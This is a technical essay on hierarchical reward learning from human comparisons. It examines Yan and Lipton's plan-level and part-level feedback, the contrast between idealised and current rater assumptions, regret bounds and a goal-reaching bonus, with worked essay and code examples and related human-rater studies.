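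Yan and Lipton also state the exception in terms of features: part-level comparisons suffice when the differences in features between plans already appear among the differences between parts. With exact linear scores, as in the example, it is enough that the differences between parts can be combined to produce the difference between plans. As printed, their condition would also count differences between attempts at two different sub-tasks. Part-level feedback would then suffice even in the task they use to prove Proposition 1, so they presumably mean attempts at the same sub-task.

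The exception means that Yan and Lipton overstate their result in the abstract, where they claim to show "the necessity of both high- and low-level feedback" when raters make comparisons. Proposition 1 establishes only that some tasks require plan-level feedback. In the introduction, they say more carefully that part-level feedback "may not be sufficient", and that developers should not use plan-level feedback when part-level feedback is enough. When part-level comparisons are enough, the bound on the system's regret falls with the square root of their number. Adding plan-level comparisons brings in another source of error and uses more of the raters' time.

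A developer training a language model often can't easily tell which case applies, because the relevant features are inside the network and no one has a complete list of them. The reward model also scores any draft of any argument, whether or not the comparisons support that score. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that scores outside the range of the data are underdetermined. If training penalises large weights, as it often does, a feature that never varied within a part tends to keep a weight near zero. In the example, this amounts to assuming that readers don't mind repetition. The system would then choose B and, if readers do mind, lose 1 point on every essay.

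A few direct comparisons between A and B would expose the mistake. With a weight of zero on repetition, the reward model predicts that A's first draft will beat B's about once in 20 comparisons. If readers dislike the repetition as much as in the second case, A will win about seven of the first ten.

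## What should a rater assume about the parts when comparing plans?

When comparing the parts cannot show which arguments an essay should make, raters have to compare plans as well. But an outline only lists points, and the quality of the finished essay depends on how well the system writes them out. A rater who sees only an outline therefore has to assume something about the quality of the missing text. Raters do not need this assumption if the parts already exist, as in experiments on summarising books, where they worked from summaries of shorter passages that a model had already written.

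Yan and Lipton consider two assumptions. Under current feedback, the rater imagines the system writing each argument as well as it does today, while under idealised feedback the rater imagines it writing every argument perfectly. For a program, the rater judges the main function by imagining either the helper functions the system would write today or perfect ones.

### When the two answers conflict

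Suppose outline X builds its case on economic data and outline Y relies on everyday examples. If the writing were perfect, the essay from X would score 9 points and the essay from Y would score 7. But the system often misreads data, so today its essay from X would score 4 and its essay from Y would score 6.

| Assumption about the parts | Value of X | Value of Y | Chance that the rater picks X |
|---|---|---|---|
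| The system writes them perfectly | 9 | 7 | 0.88 |
| The system writes them as it does now | 4 | 6 | 0.12 |

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a rater giving idealised feedback picks X with probability 0.88, and a rater giving current feedback picks Y with the same probability. The two raters are answering different questions, so neither has made a mistake.

Let d be the number of points an outline loses because the system writes imperfectly. X loses 5 and Y loses 1, so

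current gap = idealised gap − [d(X) − d(Y)] = 2 − (5 − 1) = −2

Only the difference between the two losses matters. If the system lost 5 points on both outlines, X would be worth 4 and Y 2, and both raters would prefer X. A weak system causes no conflict if it is equally weak at everything. The answers conflict when the system's skill is so uneven that the difference in losses exceeds the gap between the idealised scores.

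As the system improves, both losses shrink and the current gap approaches the idealised one. In Yan and Lipton's analysis, the bound on each part's loss falls with the square root of the number of part-level comparisons, so four times as many comparisons halve it. If the actual losses follow the same pattern, the example develops like this:

| Part-level comparisons, relative to now | Value of X | Value of Y | Chance that a rater giving current feedback picks X |
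|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 4 | 6 | 0.12 |
| 4× | 6.5 | 6.5 | 0.50 |
| 16× | 7.75 | 6.75 | 0.73 |
| 100× | 8.5 | 6.9 | 0.83 |
| No limit | 9 | 7 | 0.88 |

The question to ask depends on when the system will use the plan. A developer who needs essays this week should prefer Y, which is currently worth 2 points more. A developer who expects to collect 16 times as much part-level data before releasing the system should prefer X.

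### What the rater has to know

To give current feedback, a rater has to know how well the system handles each kind of argument in the two outlines. The rater can learn this by reading samples of the system's recent work, but if each outline has six arguments, reading one sample per argument takes as long as reading the two full essays. The rater therefore needs a shorter account of the system's strengths and weaknesses. Yan and Lipton suggest that AI tools might provide one, but leave the method to future research.

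The account also has to stay up to date. Once the system has learned to handle data, a rater who remembers its old mistakes will keep marking X down. Raters' past choices go out of date too. After a sixteenfold increase in part-level data, a well-informed rater would pick X 73% of the time, but X would still win only 12% of the time in the old records.

Yan and Lipton call this a sizeable cognitive load, but their method reduces it by training the parts first and freezing them before raters compare any plans. Raters then have to learn about only one version of the system. If the developer later improves the parts, raters have to update what they learned.

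Idealised feedback avoids this problem because the standard stays fixed while the system changes. A developer can combine comparisons from January and June, and the raters need not have seen any of the system's work. Idealised feedback also separates the quality of the plan from the skill of whoever carries it out, whereas current feedback mixes the two. *IdeaScientist* (2026), a paper on AI systems that propose research ideas, similarly notes that carrying out an idea gives more direct evidence about it but is costly and mixes the idea's quality with skill in implementing it.

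The rater has the difficult task of imagining excellent text that nobody has written and knowing what counts as perfect. In Yan and Lipton's mathematics, "perfect" means the best version this system could learn to write within the allowed length that still makes the argument the plan calls for. A rater is more likely to imagine what an excellent human writer would write.

Suppose the system can learn to score the full 7 points on Y but never more than 6 on X, however long the developer trains it. By Yan and Lipton's definition, Y is the better outline. Raters who imagine an expert's version of X would keep choosing X, and further training would never make that the right choice. To apply the definition correctly, they would need to know how good the system could become, which may be harder to find out than how good it is now.

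Yan and Lipton also assume that the system can learn to carry out every step a plan might contain, but real plans can include impossible steps. An outline might call for evidence from a survey that no one has conducted, and a main function might call a helper that predicts next month's sales exactly. If raters assume each part will be done perfectly without asking whether it can be done, such plans will look better than feasible ones. Instructions for idealised feedback should therefore tell raters to reject steps that no one could carry out.

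A developer could also start with idealised comparisons and correct them for the system's current skill. The loss on an argument is the gap between a perfect draft and the system's draft of that argument, so part-level comparisons can measure it. Subtracting the losses from the idealised values would give the current values. Yan and Lipton do not propose this, and it would require near-perfect drafts, perhaps from experts. Large losses would also be hard to measure accurately. If the gap were 5 points, raters would prefer the expert's draft more than 99% of the time, so the developer would need many comparisons, or drafts of intermediate quality, to distinguish it from a gap of 6.

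### What the mismatch does to training

Idealised feedback can make the system choose X too early, and it can also teach the reward model the wrong lesson about what makes an essay good. In Yan and Lipton's method, the reward model learns from the features of each plan as the system now carries it out, because the perfect version doesn't exist to be measured. But with idealised feedback, the rater's choice refers to the perfect version.

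Suppose an essay's score is 2 × evidence, and X and Y have these amounts of evidence:

| | Evidence now | Score now | Evidence if perfect | Score if perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 4 | 4.5 | 9 |
| Y | 3 | 6 | 3.5 | 7 |

Raters giving idealised feedback pick X 88% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of 2 points. But in the reward model's input features, X has one unit less evidence than Y. The only weight that fits is −2, so from this pair alone the reward model would learn that evidence makes an essay worse. Part-level comparisons would move the weight back towards 2, because raters who compare two drafts of one argument see the evidence actually there.

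Yan and Lipton's Lemma 2 limits how large this mismatch can be. Let N_l be the number of part-level comparisons and N_h the number of plan-level comparisons. For the plan-level comparison numbered t, let b_t be the idealised gap minus the current gap, which is 4 for X and Y. The lemma bounds the sum of the squares:

b_1² + b_2² + … + b_(N_h)² = O(N_h / N_l)

The notation O(…) means "at most some constant times", with the constant independent of N_h and N_l. The bound comes from adding up the losses:

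1. After N_l part-level comparisons, each part is worth at most about C/√N_l less than the best version, where C is a constant.
2. A plan with H_h parts therefore loses at most H_h × C/√N_l.
3. The mismatch in one comparison is the difference between two plans' losses. Neither loss can be negative, so the mismatch is no larger than the greater of the two, and its square is at most a constant divided by N_l.
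4. Adding this up over N_h comparisons gives a constant times N_h/N_l.

This leaves out a further error that arises because the method uses an imperfect simulator to predict where each policy will lead.

Dividing the sum by N_h shows that the average squared mismatch is at most of order 1/N_l, however many plans the raters compare. Improving the parts therefore reduces the mismatch, while collecting more idealised comparisons does not. In the example, with a hundred times as many part-level comparisons, X's loss falls from 5 to 0.5 and Y's from 1 to 0.1, so the mismatch falls from 4 to 0.4.

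### How much data each kind needs

Yan and Lipton use this result to bound the system's regret. Their Corollary 1 gives three rates.

| Feedback collected | Rate at which the bound shrinks | Part-level data needed to halve the N_l term |
|---|---|---|
| Part-level and idealised plan-level | N_l^(−1/4) + N_h^(−1/2) | 16 times as much |
| Part-level and current plan-level | N_l^(−1/2) + N_h^(−1/2) | 4 times as much |
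| Part-level only, where that is sufficient | N_l^(−1/2) | 4 times as much |

To halve the first term, a developer with 10,000 part-level comparisons would need 160,000 in total under idealised feedback and 40,000 under current feedback. At about two minutes per comparison, that is 5,000 extra hours of rating under idealised feedback and 1,000 under current. Halving the second term takes four times as many plan-level comparisons in either case.

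Yan and Lipton conclude that current feedback is harder for raters but makes better use of data. However, the corollary gives only upper bounds on regret. To prove that idealised feedback needs more data, they would also have to show that, on some tasks, no method of learning from it could do better than N_l^(−1/4), which they do not do.

The fourth root also appears to come from a loose step in their proof. The squared error in the learned scores depends on a quantity of the form

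‖V + b‖² = ‖V‖² + 2⟨V, b⟩ + ‖b‖²

Here V is the raters' random errors, b is the effect of the mismatch, and ‖·‖ is a kind of length that averages over the plan-level comparisons. Yan and Lipton bound ‖V‖² at order 1/N_h, ‖b‖² at order 1/N_l and the middle term at order 1/√N_l. Taking the square root of the middle term's bound gives N_l^(−1/4), the slow term in the corollary.

But the middle term can never exceed ‖V‖² + ‖b‖², because ‖V − b‖² cannot be negative. So the whole expression is at most 2‖V‖² + 2‖b‖², which is of order 1/N_h + 1/N_l. With this bound, the rest of the proof gives a rate of N_l^(−1/2) + N_h^(−1/2) for idealised feedback, the same as for current feedback. The constants may still differ, and the mismatch can still do harm while the parts are poor, but the sixteenfold requirement is a weak reason to give raters the harder task.

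The comparison also favours current feedback by assuming that raters know how well the system writes. If they believe today's system would turn X into an essay worth 7 points, but the essay would be worth 4, they overrate X by 3 points. Collecting more data doesn't correct this error unless the raters also learn more about the system.

### Can people judge a plan apart from its execution?

All of these rates assume that raters can answer the question they are given. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested whether people can follow a prescribed standard when they compare short stretches of behaviour. In their example, a vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and 50 for reaching a goal. People could compare two stretches by the points each has earned so far, or by how close each came to the best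 possible decisions, given what perfect play could still earn afterwards. The second standard resembles idealised feedback, because the rater has to imagine the rest of the task going perfectly.

People followed either standard closely when the researchers showed them the relevant quantities or trained them to use it. Changing only the wording of the question had a significant effect in some settings but not in others. When participants had to apply their training to a new task, they did not follow one of the standards at all, and the researchers suspect the training had tired them out. Asking raters to imagine perfect arguments may therefore not be enough.

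People may idealise fairly naturally in such tasks. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite earlier work in which the standard based on optimal decisions fitted people's choices better than the one based on points earned so far. But perfect driving on a small map is much easier to imagine than a perfect essay. The study also did not test a standard that assumes imperfect play afterwards, which would be closer to current feedback.

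Research ideas are closer to outlines. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had experts carry out ideas about language models that reviewers had scored in an earlier study. They randomly assigned one idea to each of 43 researchers. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had produced the other 24. The researchers spent an average of about 103 hours each running experiments and writing a four-page paper. They could change details such as the dataset but not the proposed method. A group of 58 expert reviewers, from a population similar to that of the earlier reviewers, then wrote 181 reviews of the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from.

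| Average score, from 1 to 10 | AI ideas before | AI ideas after | Human ideas before | Human ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

On overall quality, the AI ideas started 0.79 points ahead of the human ideas and finished 0.56 behind, because their scores fell by 1.35 points more. X and Y change places in the same way. The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more on all four measures. But the human ideas' final lead was not statistically significant when the researchers counted each idea once, so the study is better evidence that the AI ideas lost more than that they ended up worse.

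The early scores were also poor predictors of which individual ideas would turn out well. The correlation between overall scores before and after was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ideas, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. These estimates are very uncertain because there were only 24 AI ideas and 19 human ideas, with different reviewers at each stage. The study could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

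Some reviewers of the bare ideas gave something like idealised feedback without being told to. One wrote, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper", and added that everything depended on how the experiments turned out. The earlier study had asked for expected effectiveness, which calls for a forecast, but a reviewer with little basis for one may describe the best case instead. Developers who ask for current feedback could similarly get some idealised feedback mixed in.

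Poor execution does not seem to explain why the AI ideas lost more. Reviewers found the papers about equally faithful to the original ideas (6.48 for human ideas and 6.42 for AI ideas) and rated the code the same on average. Participants did spend less time on the AI ideas, 94 hours compared with 113 for the human ideas. Reviewers of the finished papers also considered problems that earlier reviewers had rarely raised, such as missing comparisons with existing methods and heavy computing requirements.

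Some of the AI ideas contained steps that nobody could carry out as written. One relied on a dataset that did not exist. Another proposed having native speakers and cultural experts rate a model's outputs, which helped earn it high excitement scores. The participant replaced these raters with an AI judge to save time and money, and a reviewer then criticised the lack of human evaluation. Participants made the same change to six AI ideas in total. When Si and colleagues excluded those six, the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores, so impractical evaluation plans account for only a small part of the gap.

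The main difference between comparing outlines and this study is that a researcher can test a method flawlessly and still find that it does not work, whereas a perfectly written argument is usually a good one. The idealised question should therefore be easier to answer for an essay than for a research idea, although an essay can also rely on evidence that turns out not to exist.

The reviewers also scored ideas one at a time, whereas a rater choosing between two outlines can overrate both equally without affecting the choice. Comparisons would not have removed the whole problem here, though, because the reviewers had overrated the AI ideas more than the others. Skilled people carried out all the ideas, so the study doesn't test whether raters can predict how well an AI system would carry out a plan. All the ideas were about ways of prompting language models, and essay outlines may be easier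 to judge because most readers know what a finished essay looks like.

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, asked 25 researchers to compare descriptions of two ideas for the same goal and predict which had performed better in published experiments. Five researchers judged each of 45 pairs, taking an average of 9.1 minutes per judgement. Their majority vote was correct for 48.9% of pairs, about the same as guessing. Counting only the researcher who turned out to be most accurate on each topic raised this to 60.0%.

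Individual researchers agreed with the majority 75.1% of the time. Five people tossing coins would agree with their own majority about 69% of the time, because each person's vote counts towards it. The test was also deliberately difficult, and with only 45 pairs, chance alone could move the result by about 15 percentage points in either direction, so the researchers may have had some real ability to predict the winners.

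A trained model might provide the forecasts that current feedback requires. Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search for related papers. It correctly predicted 64.4% of the same 45 outcomes and 77% of outcomes on the full test set of 1,585 pairs. Its accuracy on 35 unpublished ideas from the execution study was 63.6%. The 2025 models they tested without this training did little better than guessing. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) takes a similar approach with much smaller models. For essays, a developer could train such a model on outlines that the system has already expanded into essays, but would have to retrain it as the system improved.

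Raters also have to avoid mistaking a fluent plan for a workable one. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), a study of people using AI agents for everyday tasks, warns that plausible plans can mislead users about both the plan and its execution, and that participants may have overlooked convincing but wrong steps. In a preliminary study, *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), letting a language model refine its plan seemed to increase people's trust without helping them judge the plan more accurately. Raters can make this mistake under either assumption about the parts, but idealised feedback gives them less reason to look for trouble because they are told to assume each step will go well.

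None of these studies asked people to compare the same outlines under both assumptions. A developer could do so by asking one group of raters the current question and another the idealised question, then having both the system and expert writers turn the outlines into essays. Raters' choices between the system's essays would show how accurate the current feedback was, and their choices between the experts' essays would show roughly how accurate the idealised feedback was. The essays would need to be short enough to read in full.

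## How is a system trained from both kinds of comparison?

Yan and Lipton describe two training methods. Hier-UCB-VI learns from numerical scores for the parts and uses no feedback from raters on plans. Hier-REGIME learns from comparisons, first of parts and then of plans. They give proofs for both methods but no experiments, so the methods' value for real essays and programs depends on how well the proofs' assumptions hold.

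### The task in symbols

For example, an essay might have five arguments of 300 words each. Its plan then has H_h = 5 steps, and each argument has H_l = 300 steps of one word, for 1,500 words in all. The rater's limit is the larger of H_h and H_l, here 300 steps, so raters can reliably judge the plan or one argument but not the whole essay.

Yan and Lipton model the work as a Markov decision process, in which what happens next depends only on the current state and action. For an essay, the state s must therefore contain all the text so far. Each word earns a reward between 0 and 1, so one argument can earn at most 300 points and the essay at most 1,500.

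At each planning step, the plan policy chooses an instruction a based on s. A function g(s, a) gives the goal, which is the essay so far with the instructed argument added. A part policy then has 300 steps to reach the goal, and the next planning step starts from whatever text it has produced.

Planning is hard to learn while the part policies are still improving, because the same instruction leads to different texts and earns different rewards from one month to the next.

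### The goal-reaching bonus

If training rewards a part policy only for the quality of its own 300 words, the policy has no incentive to write the argument it was assigned. Suppose the second argument in an essay on transport is meant to show that a bus lane costs less than a new road, and the fourth argument builds on that claim. A dull draft that makes the claim scores 100 points, while a charming anecdote about a bus driver scores 250. Training would favour the anecdote, and the fourth argument would then rest on a claim that isn't in the essay. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* warned early on of this kind of problem, in which sub-agents may act in ways that do not serve the top-level agent's goals.

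To prevent this, Yan and Lipton add a bonus, written κ (kappa):

score for a part = reward for its steps + κ if the part reaches its goal, where κ = max(C, 2 × H_h × H_l)

For this essay, κ is at least 2 × 5 × 300 = 3,000. The dull draft now scores 3,100 and the anecdote still scores 250. A draft can earn at most 300 points for its writing, so better style can't make up for a missed goal.

The size of the bonus comes from the proof. A missed goal can ruin the rest of the essay, losing at most 1,500 points. It can also make the method's forecast of the rest's value wrong by up to another 1,500. Together these give the factor of 2.

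The constant C, the bonus for reaching the goal, has to be large enough that the best part policy always reaches its goal. Suppose a riskier policy earns 60 extra points but misses its goal 1% of the time. If C is 3,000, those misses lose it only 30 points on average, so training would favour the riskier policy. To prevent this, C has to be at least 6,000.

The bonus has the same purpose in the program that totals a shop's monthly sales. The helper that removes duplicates must return the records in the format that the next helper takes as input, and extra speed doesn't make up for using the wrong format.

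### Hier-UCB-VI: learning from scores

UCB stands for upper confidence bound, an optimistic estimate of how good an option could turn out to be. Hier-UCB-VI adapts UCB-VI, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and repeats four steps for each essay:

1. For each sub-task tried so far, it estimates optimistically how much the best version could earn. The estimate is the average score to date plus an allowance for uncertainty, with a deduction for missed goals. An untried sub-task gets the maximum value, 1,500.
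2. Working back from the last argument, it values each possible instruction as the estimate for that argument plus the value of the best continuation from its goal.
3. It follows the plan with the highest value. The part policies write the arguments, and a rater scores them.
4. It passes the scores to a separate learning algorithm for each sub-task, which improves the part policy.

Optimism makes the system try arguments it has rarely tried before. Suppose it estimates an argument's value by adding an allowance of 100/√n to the argument's average score after n attempts. An argument about cost has averaged 180 points over 100 attempts, so its estimate is 190. An argument about safety has averaged 170 over four attempts, so its estimate is 220 and the system tries it next. If safety still averages 170 after 100 attempts, its estimate falls to 180 and the system goes back to cost.

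In step 2, the planner assumes that every part will reach its goal, so it doesn't have to estimate the state in which half-trained part policies tend to leave the text, which would keep changing. The bonus makes this assumption more accurate as training goes on.

In Theorem 1, the regrets from the sub-tasks add up, which makes the total loss much smaller than if they compounded. Suppose each of five equally valuable arguments reaches 90% of its best possible value. If the losses add, the essay also reaches 90%. If each shortfall also reduced the value of everything after it, the fifth argument would reach only 0.9⁵, or 59%, and the whole essay about 74%. The losses add because a part that reaches its goal leaves the next part where a perfect writer would have left it. Missing a goal still adds a lot of regret, because the regret for a sub-task includes the bonus. A 1% chance of missing each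 goal adds 30 points of regret per argument, or 150 for the essay.

The theorem is most useful when the same sub-tasks recur. For example, a maze of 1,000 identical rooms with 25 positions each has 25,000 positions, but if each room has four doors, there are only 16 combinations of entrance and exit to learn. Yan and Lipton find that their method compares well with ordinary UCB-VI when the number of distinct sub-tasks times the positions within each is far below the total number of positions. In this maze, that product is 16 × 25 = 400, compared with 25,000 positions overall.

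Essays are much less repetitive. Over 10,000 essays, the system does 50,000 sub-tasks. If these fall into 20 equally common kinds, the theorem's square-root terms, one for each kind, add up to 20 × √2,500 = 1,000. If every sub-task is unique because the text before it is unique, the terms add up to 50,000, and the bound on average regret per essay doesn't fall as the number of essays grows. To avoid this, a developer would have to treat "argue about cost after an introduction" as the same sub-task whatever the introduction's exact words.

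As written, the method also uses unusually detailed feedback, with a reward for every step. In the essay, that means a score for every word. A computer can measure the running time of each line of code, but a rater would more plausibly give one score per argument, so the developer would need a learning algorithm that can use these less frequent scores.

### Hier-REGIME: learning from comparisons

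Hier-REGIME builds on REGIME, an existing method for learning from comparisons that also has proven guarantees. It assumes that a draft's reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as evidence and clarity, with the same weights for every argument. The system therefore doesn't have to learn each unique sub-task from scratch. The method works as follows:

1. A simulator predicts the features of the drafts that different part policies would write. The method picks a pair of policies whose drafts should differ in a way that earlier pairs have not covered well.
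2. The system writes the two drafts and a rater picks the better one. Steps 1 and 2 repeat for N_l pairs.
3. The method fits the weights to the raters' choices with the Bradley–Terry model.
4. For each sub-task, it selects the part policy with the highest predicted score and freezes it.
5. It picks informative pairs of plans in the same way, predicting the features of each plan as the frozen part policies would carry it out.
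6. Raters compare N_h pairs of plans, giving either idealised or current feedback.
7. The method refits the weights and selects the plan policy with the highest predicted score.

Suppose eight earlier pairs each differed by one unit of evidence and none differed in clarity. The method keeps a tally for each feature, which starts at 1 here and grows by the square of each difference, so the tallies are now 9 for evidence and 1 for clarity. A new pair that differs by one unit of evidence has an information score of √(1/9) = 0.33, while a pair that differs by one unit of clarity scores √(1/1) = 1. The method picks the second pair because raters have not yet shown how much clarity matters.

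These scores do not depend on the raters' answers, so a developer could choose all the pairs of parts in advance and send them to many raters at once, then do the same for the plans after freezing the parts.

Freezing the parts also makes the search for informative pairs much smaller. With ten possible plans and four possible part policies for each of five arguments, there are 10 × 4⁵ = 10,240 complete systems and about 52 million pairs. With the parts frozen, only 45 pairs of plans remain. Yan and Lipton show that this restricted search is enough to compete with the best combination of plan and parts, provided the raters have compared enough parts first.

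The paper is inconsistent about step 7. The printed algorithm refits the weights to the plan-level choices alone, while the appendix formula also uses the part-level choices. Using both seems wiser, since a few hundred outlines may barely differ in features such as clarity.

### Where the remaining loss comes from

Theorem 2 splits the regret of the finished system into four terms.

| Source of loss | What reduces it |
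|---|---|
| The part policies write worse arguments than the best possible ones | More part-level comparisons |
| The learned weights misjudge which plan is better | More plan-level comparisons, or fewer features |
| The simulator mispredicts the value of the best plan | A better simulator and fewer missed goals |
| The simulator mispredicts the value of the chosen plan | A better simulator and fewer missed goals |

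The simulator appears twice because choosing a plan means comparing two predictions. Suppose the best plan is worth 80 points but the simulator predicts 76, while another plan is worth 75 and the simulator predicts 78. The system picks the second plan and loses 5 points. The two errors, 4 and 3, add up to 7, which is the most the system could lose from errors of this size.

The simulator has to be extremely accurate. If its predictions drift from reality by ε′ per step, the bound on its error includes a term proportional to H_h³ × H_l² × ε′. For the five-argument essay, that term is 11.25 million times ε′, so a drift of one in a million could add about 11 points of error, before counting the constants.

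This is less of a problem for essays than it sounds. Adding a word to a text has only one possible result, so the developer can run the part policies and measure what they write. This takes computing time, and averages over a sample of drafts are not exact, but no rater has to read the drafts. A program that only transforms data is just as easy to run. A simulator is much harder to build for an agent that negotiates with customers or changes a live website, because what happens next depends partly on how other people react.

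### Goals in essays and code

Both proofs assume that some part policy can reach every goal with certainty within the allowed number of steps. They also define the goal as a single state, which in the maze is a position at a door. An agent can reach it by many routes, and the next room is the same whichever route it took.

In the essay example, however, the goal has to mean any text that makes the assigned argument. The state is the text itself, so if the goal were a single state, only one exact draft could reach it and raters would have nothing to compare. With the broader goal, the next part can start from many different texts, some easier to continue than others, so the proofs' assumption of a single known starting point is only approximately true.

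Code suits part-by-part comparison better than essays do, because if two helper functions both return the correct list in the agreed format, the rest of the program works the same with either one. This holds only if the specification covers everything the other functions rely on, including how the helper handles empty files and malformed dates.

The goals also have to be good. Regret measures the distance from the best system that uses the given goals, so a system can have almost no regret and still write poor essays if people divide the work badly. Yan and Lipton argue that people already know useful goals from experience, because they outline essays before writing them. If people propose several ways to divide the work, the developer can treat them as further options to explore and use the same optimistic method to find the best one, but only among those proposed.

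Ahuja, Kopparapu and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical reinforcement learning with natural language subgoals*, call finding the right set of sub-goals a main challenge. They took sub-goals in everyday language from people who were solving tasks in a simulated 3D world. The resulting agents did better than agents that copied experts and hierarchical agents trained without these sub-goals. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in StarCraft II with Human Expertise in Subgoals Selection*, used human expertise to break up tasks in a strategy game. *MENTOR* (2024) combines human guidance on sub-goals with a limit on their difficulty, to keep them reachable.

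### Can raters supply the bonus?

In Hier-UCB-VI, the developer adds κ to the scores. In Hier-REGIME, κ is one of the weights learned from comparisons, and Yan and Lipton assume that the developer can raise it above any chosen threshold through instructions to raters. This last assumption is probably the least realistic one they make about raters.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 10-point gap already means that raters pick the better draft 99.995% of the time. To allow for realistic mistakes, suppose instead that drafts of one argument differ in style by at most 3 points, so that raters choose correctly 95% of the time at the largest gap. Five arguments can then total up to 15 points, and the bonus has to be 30. A dull draft on the assigned argument would beat a brilliant one off the subject by 27 points, so raters would have to pick the wrong draft only about twice in a trillion comparisons.

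If a rater presses the wrong button once in a hundred comparisons, their choices imply a bonus of about 4.6, however strongly the instructions emphasise the goal. A bonus of that size outweighs 3 points of style within one argument, but not the 12 points at stake in the four arguments that may follow. In some of their experiments, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also found that instructions did not change people's choices at all.

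A large bonus also weakens the guarantee. The bound on the error in the learned weights is proportional to 1/γ, where

γ = 1 / (2 + e^M + e^(−M))

and M is the largest possible gap between two scores. A gap of 3 makes 1/γ about 22, while a gap of 30 makes it about 10 trillion. Yan and Lipton treat γ as a constant, which hides this cost. *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (2025), a theoretical study of graded scores for whole runs, has a similar problem: the width of its confidence interval grows exponentially with the limit on the size of the rewards.

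The developer can avoid both difficulties by directly setting the weight of the feature that records whether each part reached its goal, which Hier-REGIME already needs. Raters would then compare only drafts that make the assigned argument, and the gaps between them would be small enough to measure.

The bonus may not have to be as large as the proof requires, either. In the appendix, halving the allowed regret doubles the lower limit on κ, because the proof bounds the chance of a missed goal using the largest possible reward for style. If that maximum is 300, κ is 6,000 and the part policy scores within 30 points of the best, the bound is (300 + 30)/6,000 = 5.5%, and it can't fall below 5% however good the policy gets.

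The definition of C allows a tighter bound, because a policy that misses its goal with probability m can gain at most C × m points of style. A policy within e points of the best score therefore misses with probability at most e/(κ − C). If C is 3,000, the bound is 30/3,000 = 1%, and it falls towards zero as the part policy improves. A fixed bonus somewhat above C would then be enough.

### Features and attention

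The features in a weighted sum can depend on the whole text so far, which makes the sum less restrictive than it looks. For example, one feature could count repeated points, and another could measure whether an argument follows from the one before. But the developer has to know these features in advance, and adding more requires more data. For a given level of regret, the number of plan-level comparisons in Yan and Lipton's bound grows with the square of the number of features, so going from 10 features to 1,000 would multiply that number by 10,000.

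The theory also assumes that raters are equally reliable on anything within their limit. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) examines what happens when raters notice some differences more easily than others. In Xing's model, the gap between two options implied by raters' choices is the true gap multiplied by an attention factor, plus any habitual leaning towards one option. A factor that is the same for every comparison only rescales the scores, but one that varies can make the Bradley–Terry model rank options wrongly, even when most raters choose correctly in every pair.

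For example, suppose raters compare three drafts equally often. They prefer A to B 52% of the time, A to C 55% of the time and B to C 80% of the time. A is the best draft, and it wins more than half of its comparisons with each of the others. But B wins 64% of its comparisons overall and A wins only 53.5%, so the fitted model ranks B first. This could happen if C has an error that is obvious beside B but hard to spot beside A.

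Xing found more circularity in Chatbot Arena's votes on pairs of language models than sampling noise would explain, which is consistent with this concern because no single set of scores can reproduce it. Those votes do not contrast parts with plans, but raters' attention could easily differ between the two, because they read the parts and have to imagine much of what a plan would produce. If their attention to plans is half as strong, a true gap of 2 points between two plans looks like a gap of 1. A method that fits one set of weights to both kinds of comparison would treat that gap as equal to a true 1-point gap between parts.

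Choosing informative pairs does not solve this. In Xing's analysis, the number of comparisons needed to tell which option is better grows with the inverse square of attention, so half the attention requires four times as many comparisons. A pair can differ greatly in an important feature and still teach the system little if raters don't notice the difference.

### What the length limit leaves out

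The rater's limit applies to the number of steps in a part, not to the text before it. Yan and Lipton do not discuss this, but it follows from their definitions. A sub-task is an instruction and the current state, and in the essay the state is all the text so far. A rater comparing two versions of the fifth argument has 600 new words to read but may also need the previous 1,200 to judge whether the argument follows from them.

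If a different rater handles each argument and reads everything before it, the five raters read 600, 900, 1,200, 1,500 and 1,800 words. The total is 6,000 words, twice as many as for comparing two complete essays. A single rater who works through the essay in order and remembers it reads only 3,000 words, the same as for comparing complete essays, and gives five answers instead of one. But that rater has to keep up to 1,200 words of earlier text in mind, four times the supposed limit.

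Dividing the work shortens each judgement only if the judge can read a brief description instead of the earlier parts. For code, a helper function's specification is often enough. A programmer who knows what records go in and what should come out can compare two versions of a helper that removes duplicates. For an essay, the obvious substitute is the outline, but it shows only which points came earlier, not how well the text established them.

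### Experiments with robots and games

Researchers were using separate feedback on goals and their execution before this theory. The 2019 survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* describes a method in which a trainer approves a step if both the chosen goal and the agent's execution are right. If only the execution is wrong, the trainer supplies the correct action. The survey highlights a hybrid version in which people taught the agent which goals to choose and the agent learned to reach them by trial and error. These trainers gave corrections, which contain more information than a choice between two attempts but require the trainer to know the right answer.

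Pinsler, Akrour and colleagues (2018), in *Sample and Feedback Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, came closer to training a system at two levels from comparisons. In one simulated task, a robot chose whether to throw a ball from the left or the right of a hilly landscape, and then the joint angles and speeds for the throw. A program standing in for the human rater compared successive throws using a hidden score based on accuracy and effort, with random noise added.

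The robot learned a reward model from how far each ball landed from the target and how fast it left the arm. After 500 throws, it chose the correct side 97% of the time. A version that learned directly from the six numbers describing the arm's movement was correct 75% of the time. The robot could also skip comparisons that were unlikely to teach it much. In runs of 200 throws, one setting reduced comparisons to about 60 with little loss of performance, and a stricter one reduced them to about 10 with some loss of accuracy.

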